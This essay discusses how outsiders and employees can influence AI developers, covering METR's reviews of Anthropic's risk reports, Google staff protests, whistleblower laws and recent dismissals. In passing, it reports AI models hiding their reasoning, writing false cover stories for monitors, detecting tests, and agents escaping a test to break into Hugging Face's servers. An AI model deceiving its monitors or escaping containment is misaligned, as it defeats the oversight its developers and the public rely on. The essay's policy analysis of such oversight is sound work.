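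If the engineer does publish the suspicion itself, the post should separate the facts from the engineer's inferences, say where each fact comes from, and estimate the probability that the suspicion is correct. A 2015 experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn offers some support for including a probability. Volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads, using forecasts and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but the volunteers followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

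A careful version might read:

> The firm bought two robotics companies this year, according to its own announcements. Four researchers who joined it have published nothing since. From this I infer a small chance, perhaps one in fifteen, that it has an unannounced AGI project. I have no inside information. If the researchers' work turns up in an ordinary product, I will say I was wrong. I asked the firm on 3 March who reviews this work for safety, and it has not replied.

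Without the sentence about being wrong, people could fit any later event to the suspicion. They could treat the release of a robot as evidence of what the firm had been building, or treat the lack of any release as evidence of its secrecy. The engineer gives readers a way to check the suspicion by saying in advance what would count against it, as Baker did when he named a month.

Even this version may not be worth publishing at 6%. The decision rule compares speaking publicly with silence, but the engineer could also tell a regulator. Suppose a private report to an official who can demand records has a gain of 6, a race risk of 0.5 and a false-alarm harm of 0.2. These numbers are also invented, on the assumption that an official can check quietly and that few people hear about a mistake. The threshold for reporting is then 0.2 / 5.7, or about 3.5%. If going public has the values in the first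 row of the earlier table, it is better than silence when the suspicion has more than an 11% chance of being right, but better than a private report only when that chance is above about 24%. At 6%, the engineer should report privately rather than publish.

This depends on an official having the power and the will to investigate. Without one, the gain from a private report may be close to zero. The race risk may also be larger than 0.5 if the official works for a government that might start its own project, as Szilard's reader did. In that case the engineer could go to an independent safety researcher or an experienced reporter, who can look for better evidence before anyone publishes.

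## What gives outsiders influence over a developer

A private report or a public post does some good only if the developer then behaves differently. Outsiders have *influence* over a developer when they cause it to act differently than it otherwise would have. They can have plenty of *access*, which is permission to talk to its staff or look at its systems, and be heard, meaning that somebody there listens and perhaps replies, without having any influence.

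In October 2026, for example, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised nine of Anthropic's recent actions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei called four of the nine ordinary business, defended two changes to the company's safety policies on the grounds that they kept the company flexible, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the other three better, including a letter to Congress that it had already walked back. Calvin got a detailed response from the person in charge, but the concessions were about things Anthropic had already said or done.

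Influence is also hard to prove, since a developer that changes course after a complaint may have been planning to anyway. Five conditions plausibly make influence more likely. The outsider needs to reach someone who can make the decision, and to do so before the developer commits to a plan. Technical credibility helps, as does leverage, meaning something the developer would lose by refusing, such as staff, money, legal permission or its good name. The request should also be something the developer can carry out and somebody else can check.

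### A polite word with Google

*Google may be trying to take over the world* was posted in January 2014, just after its author learned that Google was buying DeepMind. It asked whether anyone had had "a polite word" with Google's experts about "not killing all humans by sheer accident". Some who replied thought such a conversation had more or less happened. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, knew the arguments about AI risk, as did Jaan Tallinn, who had ties to DeepMind and was a major donor to the safety institute MIRI. Another participant said that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had talked to DeepMind about safety standards.

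Several Google employees also posted on LessWrong, but one participant guessed that only someone senior could steer the company. One of the employees agreed that the average employee was unlikely to have much influence. That is probably true of one employee acting alone, but Google staff who protested together in 2018 had much more influence.

The most concrete proposal was that Google let its brightest people spend two weeks talking to MIRI full-time. Each would then write a report on whether Google should give the talks more time, accept MIRI's position or ignore it, and MIRI could comment on the drafts. The proposer hoped the reports would settle the matter at least for outsiders, who could see what a group of independent experts had concluded.

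A critic objected that society can't work that way, and compared the proposal to asking the best physicists at CERN to spend two weeks with a random "autodidact" who thought their particle collider would make a black hole and swallow the Earth. The proposer replied that the collider did get independent safety reviews, and wished somebody would do the same for AI. The critic thought Google's new ethics board was the equivalent.

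Google could easily have spared ten researchers for two weeks, but not for every group with an alarming theory, so it would have needed some way to choose. The critic suggested hearing out people who had written a popular programming language or built an AI that played some game really well. Persuading a few clever people was not enough, because anyone who pitches a stupid idea to enough clever people will persuade some of them. DeepMind met this standard, but the critic thought MIRI did not.

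MIRI had heard similar advice before. In a recorded 2011 call with Tallinn, Holden Karnofsky said that if the institute really had unusual insights into AGI, it should be able to turn some of them into useful products, such as speech recognition or translation programs. These would bring in money and prestige and test whether the insights were any good. Tallinn replied that this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have some other use as well. His point about priorities is fair, but it doesn't help someone at Google who doesn't know the institute decide whom to believe.

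Outsiders without a visible track record can also look sinister when they contact a developer. In 2013 mathbabe described the institute's circle as "infiltrating Google", partly because Google's director of research had spoken at its conference. A commenter with friends in that circle thought the institute achieved little because it was cut off from the practical work of building AI, and hoped that talking to companies like Google would help.

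The critic in the 2014 thread also argued that if the risk were real, the most accomplished people in the field would be worried about it. By that standard, the case for the risk is much more credible now. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that some researchers and industry leaders think the danger of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. Their standing has probably done more to get people to consider the idea than any improvement in how MIRI explained it.

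### DeepMind's ethics board

While the forum wondered who might speak to Google, DeepMind's owners had already done so as they negotiated the company's sale to Google. *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the two companies, says that co-founder Demis Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale and that DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported that Google also had to create an ethics board as a condition of the sale. A press report quoted by the blog Afflictor said this board would have the authority to determine how Google could use AI research.

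DeepMind had a lot of leverage in its sale to Google. Reported prices range from $400 million in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* to $600 million in *DeepMind and Google*. Facebook was a rival buyer and had reportedly been in serious talks with DeepMind late the previous year, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m*. Hassabis was also negotiating before anyone had signed, with people who had the authority to agree, and nobody at Google could dismiss DeepMind as technically ignorant.

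Google agreed to an ethics board, though it probably would not have proposed one itself. A participant in the forum thread recalled that DeepMind had been considering a board before the sale, so the idea seems to have come from the sellers. Outsiders such as Tallinn may have had some influence on them, though that is a guess.

It is much less clear what the board then did. The public learned of the board only through a leak, and people guessed at its purpose. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked whether it was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to save humanity from extinction. One forum participant suspected that it would deal with more ordinary matters, such as keeping drug companies that paid Google from biasing the results of medical searches.

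In January 2017, three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board or what it discussed, or to confirm publicly that it had ever officially met. The newspaper had asked DeepMind and Google several times and received one answer on the record. Senior people at DeepMind did confirm that the board existed, and cited it as part of the company's effort to "lead the way" on ethics.

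DeepMind never again had as strong a bargaining position. It later tried and failed to gain more legal independence from Google, and in 2023 Google merged it with another Google AI team. In August 2026, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that Hassabis, who had negotiated the promise, was stepping back from day-to-day control of DeepMind.

The founders got a promise from Google because they owned something it wanted, but they lost most of that leverage when they sold it. They could presumably find out whether the board met, but by then they worked for Google, and complaining in public would have been awkward. A promise to publish the members' names within six months would have been less ambitious than a board with power over all of Google's AI research, but any journalist could have checked whether Google kept it.

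### Is it ever too late?

Hassabis made his demand before the sale. Whether an outsider must also act before a developer has designed its AI depends on what developers already know and how easily they can make a finished system safe.

In the 2011 call, Tallinn said that developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". If ignorance were the main obstacle, a good explanation would often be enough to change what they did. But Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead AGI developer, already knew the argument, and Google's AGI work continued. Tallinn quoted Looks as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

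Tallinn had compared AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who was also on the call, said there might not be a bomb, or it might look nothing like what they imagined. He worried that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones "most likely to set off the bomb". Karnofsky thought people who understood so little about the bomb might do better to work on something else.

Tallinn was right that the arguments had not reached everyone, and they have since spread widely. But several people who took them seriously responded by building AI themselves, including the founders of OpenAI and later Amodei at Anthropic. Amodei's warning describes this rather well. Knowing about the danger changed what these people did, but not in the way someone worried about a race would have wanted.

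Two years later Karnofsky and Amodei met with Yudkowsky, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt (transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2014). Yudkowsky said he had "never held out much hope" of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" and handing it results that would make its AI safe. He expected success only from a project that had worked with an extraordinary level of concern from the beginning.

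His argument was about systems that modify themselves. An error in the part that controls the modifications can permanently change the system's goals, and each modification is another chance for one. The designers therefore have to decide early which parts need rigorous guarantees and which can have looser ones. Someone might be able to salvage pieces of a finished system, but probably could not make the whole system safe. He thought testing would not solve this, because a superintelligent system would be in circumstances that no test had covered.

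Steinhardt saw a trade-off between technical safety research and outreach. The more research people do, the later in development they can use it. If developers build safety in from the start, they need less research, but outsiders have to do much more outreach to persuade them. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build in 10 or 20 years with ordinary statistical methods, and doubted that including it would make a larger AI dangerous. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include it if the learning algorithm was well understood and it did not control how the AI changed itself.

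If Yudkowsky is right, an outsider has to find the right team before it chooses a design, which is impossible if nobody knows about the project. Steinhardt's view implies that an outsider with good enough techniques can still influence a team after it has chosen one.

Developers have since tried the late approach on a huge scale. They train a model on an enormous amount of data, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The further training improves behaviour a great deal, which supports Steinhardt's view for systems of today's ability, but it doesn't settle whether the approach will work for much more capable ones. When METR reviewed Anthropic's safety in October 2026, it thought the risk of catastrophe was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training.

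Yudkowsky pictured a project run by a stranger. He was wrong in at least one case, because Amodei, one of the people he was arguing with, now runs a leading developer.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts, including unredacted ones, so METR could object before the company committed itself in public.

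The clearest sign of influence comes from a later review, in which METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. In the review, published in May 2026, METR found that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published a second version of its own review to match the expected changes.

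A request to count a missing answer correctly is easy to carry out, and anyone with both versions of the report can check whether the change was made. But it changes only the report, not the models. METR also agreed with the report's conclusion based on other evidence, so this review did not test whether Anthropic would accept a finding that required it to stop using a model.

The October review covered more serious matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed its models as of 15 July, including an internal one, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than the best model Anthropic had announced. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. They called its case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (a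 model having harmful aims of its own). After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Someone who had read only the public report could not have found this out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

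By then Anthropic had offered METR much more. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got Anthropic equipment and space in its offices. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Anthropic gave up its veto. Anthropic kept the right to redact material in narrow categories such as customer data and the design of its models, and METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

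METR may not deserve much credit for this change. For about two months, news of AI agents going beyond their instructions had come out every week or two. AI companies had also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators. Bad publicity and political pressure had probably created an opening, and METR had the expertise to use it.

In November METR published a broader investigation, based on the private risk report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

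*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but it would have been equally consistent with a speed-up of 1.5.

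According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public could not see a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic's reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate concern. But for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced in October. METR could say that redactions had happened and which conclusions depended on them, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

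METR saw more in November than in October, but Anthropic removed more of what METR wanted to publish. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy good practices, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and everyone could tell a competent evaluator from one that is friendly to the company. People would still have to trust METR's honesty, but they would not have to rely on its judgement, as they largely do after the November redactions.

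*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's arrangement with Anthropic is close to worthless, because METR has too few staff, is not really independent, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

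The October review harshly criticized Anthropic's reasoning, which is some evidence against the charge of bias. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. METR's only leverage is the damage it could do to Anthropic's reputation by saying publicly that its access had been ended.

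### When nobody knows the developer

METR could at least name the company, call it and read its report, but an engineer who suspects a hidden project may not be able to do any of these things.

| Condition | Undisclosed model | Stealth lab | Covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The company's executives and safety staff | Founders and investors | Nobody |
| Timing | Before staff start using the next model | Before the next investment or chip deal | Unknown |
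| Leverage | Customers, staff, regulators, reputation | Investors, chip suppliers, future recruits | Laws that bind everyone, and the consciences of the staff |
| Technical credibility | Experience of testing earlier models | General expertise, but no published work to examine | General expertise only |
| A request someone can check | Let evaluators test internal models, and publish what they find | Name an independent reviewer | None |

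An outsider without leverage has to find someone who has it. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has no customers who could leave, and the engineer would probably get no reply from Ilya Sutskever. Nvidia, however, saw the company's research when it was about to invest. An investor in that position could make its funding conditional on an independent safety review and ask for the reviewer to be named publicly. The engineer can suggest this to investors before the next funding round. Once they have invested, they will have much less to bargain with, as DeepMind's founders did after the sale.

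Outsiders who don't know that a covert project exists cannot meet with its developer or confirm that it has done what they asked. They can only address everyone who might be involved, through professional norms, general arguments and law.

General arguments sometimes reach the right person. Looks recommended Yudkowsky's writing to a room full of developers, and Yudkowsky did not need to know what any of them were building. A programmer on a covert project could read the same essays, or belong to a professional society whose code of ethics forbids work on powerful AI that no independent person has reviewed. The writer would never learn whether the essays had any effect, and Looks's case suggests that someone can agree with the warning and keep building.

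A legislature could require safety reviews of every project above a certain size, whether or not the developer agreed. The law would apply even to projects that officials hadn't heard of, but they could enforce it only after finding the project, and someone who works there would be best placed to tell them about it.

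## Employees who report from inside

The engineer's former colleague, who changed the subject at dinner, may already know what the engineer has spent a year trying to guess. One authenticated log from the colleague would be better evidence than all the hiring notices and chip orders the engineer could collect, but handing it over could end the colleague's career.

### The whistleblower pledge

In 2013, the year of Edward Snowden's leaks, *Snowdenizing UFAI* proposed encouraging AI researchers to behave like him. It described the American defence and intelligence agencies as a top candidate to build AGI, because they had the money and could hire some of the best people. It argued that staff who raised safety worries internally would probably achieve nothing, and therefore suggested a "UFAI Whistleblower Pledge", in which researchers would promise to fight unsafe AGI development through internal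 channels, with outside allies, "or even by revealing the risks to the public".

The author was more interested in the fear of leaks than in the leaks themselves. Managers who knew that many good researchers might talk could not fully trust anyone, and would take precautions that slowed the whole project. After Snowden's leaks, for example, American agencies began requiring two people to be present when anyone opened certain sensitive files. The effect would be largest if only a handful of people could build AGI and many of them disliked authority. When someone asked for evidence that brilliant people are more rebellious than others, the author admitted having only a general impression.

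Several participants objected that a secret project would simply not hire anyone who had signed. One expected such organisations to be the pledge's biggest supporters, because they could use it to see whom to avoid, and would then employ fewer people who cared about safety. The author replied that turning away good researchers slows a project down, and that some people who shared the pledge's values would never have said so publicly. This is a good argument for holding those values, but not for signing a pledge. Another participant had the better idea that people with no prospect of building AGI could promise money to anyone who suffered for exposing a dangerous project. This would help whistleblowers without identifying them in advance.

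Leaks are also rare. One critic noted that about five million people in the United States held security clearances, and guessed that 10 to 20 of them had leaked for ethical reasons in two decades. The higher figure works out to one leak a year among five million people, which would give a project with 1,000 staff a 1 in 5,000 chance of such a leak each year. The author replied that managers worry about leaks anyway, and that a single leak is enough to do the damage.

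The critic's rate is probably far too low for AI companies. Most people with clearances never see anything that would shock the public, and those who leak secrets risk prison, whereas AI company employees mainly risk their jobs and a lawsuit. More than two dozen people talked to Axios for one November 2026 article about unreleased models.

Another objection was that a cautious country would fall behind. The post quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the government might prevent AI because of its dangers. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. A participant added that a government might respond to a leak by speeding up its project and hiding it better. Someone else pointed to the Manhattan Project, where spies had helped the Soviet Union, and argued that the United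 States would have been better off choosing its scientists more carefully, even if that had delayed the bomb by several years. Others thought the spies had mattered much less.

The author never claimed the pledge was a sufficient safeguard. Some participants also doubted that Snowden had changed anything, which was hard to judge so soon after his disclosures. In 2015 Congress ended one programme he had revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but let other large surveillance programmes continue.

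### Google in 2018

Google's staff exposed two secret projects in 2018, which makes it possible to check the author's claim about fear.

The first was the company's work on Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. Employees had been arguing about it internally when Gizmodo reported it on 6 March 2018. By early April more than 3,100 had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. The following week Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

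The protests almost certainly caused this decision. Leaked emails showed that managers had hoped the contract would grow from $15 million to $250 million a year, so Google was giving up business it wanted. Greene also reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The protests changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles.

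The second project was Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China. Google began it in the spring of 2017, and The Intercept revealed it on 1 August 2018. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter demanding more say over the ethics of their work, and in November several hundred publicly called on Google to cancel the project. The research scientist Jack Poulson resigned in protest. In December Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans to launch a search engine in China "right now", and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

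It is harder to say how much the protests contributed this time, because Vice President Mike Pence, human rights groups and members of Google's privacy team had also demanded that Google stop. According to The Intercept, engineers had been studying what people searched for on a Chinese website that Google owned, and the privacy team learned of this only from the leak. After the team complained, the engineers lost access to the data, which badly set back their work. The leak was probably necessary for any of this, since people could not object to Dragonfly without knowing about it.

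Fear of leaks had not stopped Google from starting either project, but it affected how Dragonfly operated. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff knew about it, and managers reportedly avoided taking notes at important meetings. This secrecy caused roughly the inconvenience the 2013 post predicted, but it also kept the privacy team from reviewing how the engineers used people's searches. An AI company that fears leaks might hide a new model from some of its own safety staff, which would make the project slower and more dangerous.

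Employees may also have less influence now. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with Israel. Dismissing employees is easier when a company has plenty of applicants, and easier still if AI does much of its engineers' work. An employee who thinks a model is hiding its reasoning also has much more to explain to the public than one who reports a censored search engine, which people could understand from a single memo.

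### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Until 2024, OpenAI could take back departing employees' shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking shares worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements in May 2024, and said it would release people who had already signed.

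On 4 June, thirteen people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
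- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request was the most ambitious, since it would let employees decide when the other channels had failed. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline". A hotline run by the company does not help much if its leaders are the problem. One signatory, Jacob Hilton, credited OpenAI for changing its exit agreements, but said in a post quoted by Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

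OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent board members a memo about what he considered poor security against spies. OpenAI's official reason was a leak. Aschenbrenner had shared a document with outside researchers, but said he had removed anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him that it dismissed him rather than warning him because of the memo. If his account is accurate, he lost his job partly because he reported a danger internally.

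### Whom the law protects

The law has improved since then, but how well it protects employees of AI companies still depends on their jobs, the kind of danger they report and whom they tell.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
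| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected violation of law | In force |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and contractors | A suspected violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| EU whistleblower rules, applied to the AI Act | Anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | Reporting channel open since November 2025; protection for these reports since August 2026 |
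| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and a similar amendment to the defence bill | AI employees; the amendment adds contractors | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Pending in Congress |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee can report such a risk to California's attorney general, to a federal authority or to someone inside the company with the power to act. If the company punishes the employee and the case goes to court, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same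 without the report.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who is eligible for protection. A chip engineer who happened to see alarming test results would probably not qualify, because assessing such risks isn't part of the engineer's job. The most powerful companies must provide an anonymous internal channel, but only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a stealth lab that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, does not have to provide one. Anonymity would offer little protection there anyway, since a company of about 50 people could easily guess who had complained.

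Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face to show why it matters how a law defines the danger. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that agents might escape from the test and break into another company's servers. To be protected under SB 53, the employee would have needed good reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, or to think that OpenAI was breaking that law. A "substantial and specific danger" is much easier to show, and courts have interpreted this phrase for decades in cases brought by government employees. Sayidali and colleagues are campaigning for stronger protection, but the wording of the laws supports them on this point.

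The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of these protections. All three would protect reports made inside or outside the company and stop employers from forcing disputes over those reports into private arbitration. None had become law by early December 2026.

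The EU's channel lets people report anonymously to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It accepts reports about American companies that offer models in Europe, but EU rules would probably not help someone dismissed in San Francisco. EU law protects some people who go public, for example if they first reported to the authorities and nothing happened in time, or if the danger is imminent. The American laws and bills are mainly designed for reports to officials or managers, so someone who takes confidential evidence straight to a newspaper has much less protection than someone who takes it to the attorney general.

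Even an employee protected by law may be unable to prove retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denied the accusation. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI has sued the company, claiming that it dismissed him for repeatedly warning about its chatbot (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). Outsiders can't tell from a dismissal alone whether it was retaliation, and other employees may decide not to risk reporting.

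### A resignation from Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. The post had more than 115 million views within days. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before receiving any shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

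Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere. It also counts against the suspicion that AI employees talk about doom to make their company's products sound powerful. It isn't evidence that he is right about the danger. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure to race would lead to. He also mentioned that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which AI companies had already reported.

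Coxon's warning was therefore mostly an informed opinion about the whole industry and offered little evidence about any undisclosed model. It became more credible when Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

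Politicians noticed, and one House Democrat told Solender that Congress should "act with urgency" (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside AI companies, while the council considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Coxon received this invitation without having revealed any secret.

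### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They denied mishandling sensitive information and said that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

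OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were dismissed. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

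Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because of what they were telling outsiders. Nobody can settle this without seeing the rule and the messages, and OpenAI has published neither. OpenAI has good reason to control what leaves the company, since a document about monitoring could help a competitor or someone trying to evade the monitoring. But an outside evaluator depends on employees who feel able to answer its questions frankly. If they now ask a lawyer before each reply, METR will learn less, regardless of who was right about these three researchers.

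SB 53 is unlikely to protect what the safety researchers told METR, even though it was written for employees like them. The law protects reports to government authorities and to people inside the company, and METR is a private non-profit. Legislators could fix this by also protecting reports to evaluators that the company has invited in.

### More than two dozen sources

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought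 researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted by Axios, denied that the unreleased models were much stronger or that staff were worried.

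The article is strong evidence about what employees believe but weaker evidence about the models. Readers cannot examine the tests, and the two dozen employees are not independent witnesses, since colleagues who talk every day may all have heard about the same few alarming results. This is less of a problem because they work at two competing companies, and neither group would normally see the other's tests.

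Some of their claims about capability can be checked. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. People outside Anthropic could read the proof without access to the model. There is no comparable public evidence that the models are impossible to control.

The article also describes how companies might decide that their best models are too dangerous to release but keep using them internally. There would then be more undisclosed models, and outsiders would depend even more on employees to find out what those models can do. An employee who persuades a company not to release a model has therefore achieved only part of what safety requires, as Anthropic concedes in its own statement.

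### What an insider must show

Suppose the engineer's former colleague posts, "The intelligence explosion has started. I have seen it." Many people would dismiss this as hype, even from a verified employee. AI companies employ thousands of people, many sincerely excited about their work and paid partly in shares. Suppose there is a 90% chance that at least one of them posts something like this in a month with a real breakthrough, and a 60% chance in an ordinary month. With these invented numbers, the post is only one and a half times as likely if the breakthrough is real, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

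Leaving the company helps only a little. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that warnings about the urgency of AI's dangers "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry" (Fortune, 2024), and he hoped to be more convincing from outside. But the Right to Warn signatories, most of whom had left, still faced the complaint that they gave few details (Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). The complaint was accurate but a little unfair, since they were partly protesting confidentiality agreements.

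A believable warning has to contain something that would be hard to produce if the warning were false. The colleague could describe a particular test, with its date, the model's internal name, what the model did and who received the results. An official could then ask the company for that record, and the company would have to produce it, refuse or lie. The official would therefore not have to trust the colleague, although most readers still would. The model's outputs are also useful if someone can check them without the model. A new mathematical proof can show that a model is very capable, but it doesn't show whether the model obeys its developers. To judge that, an investigator would need complete logs, including the model's instructions, because a dramatic extract might come from a test that deliberately provoked the model.

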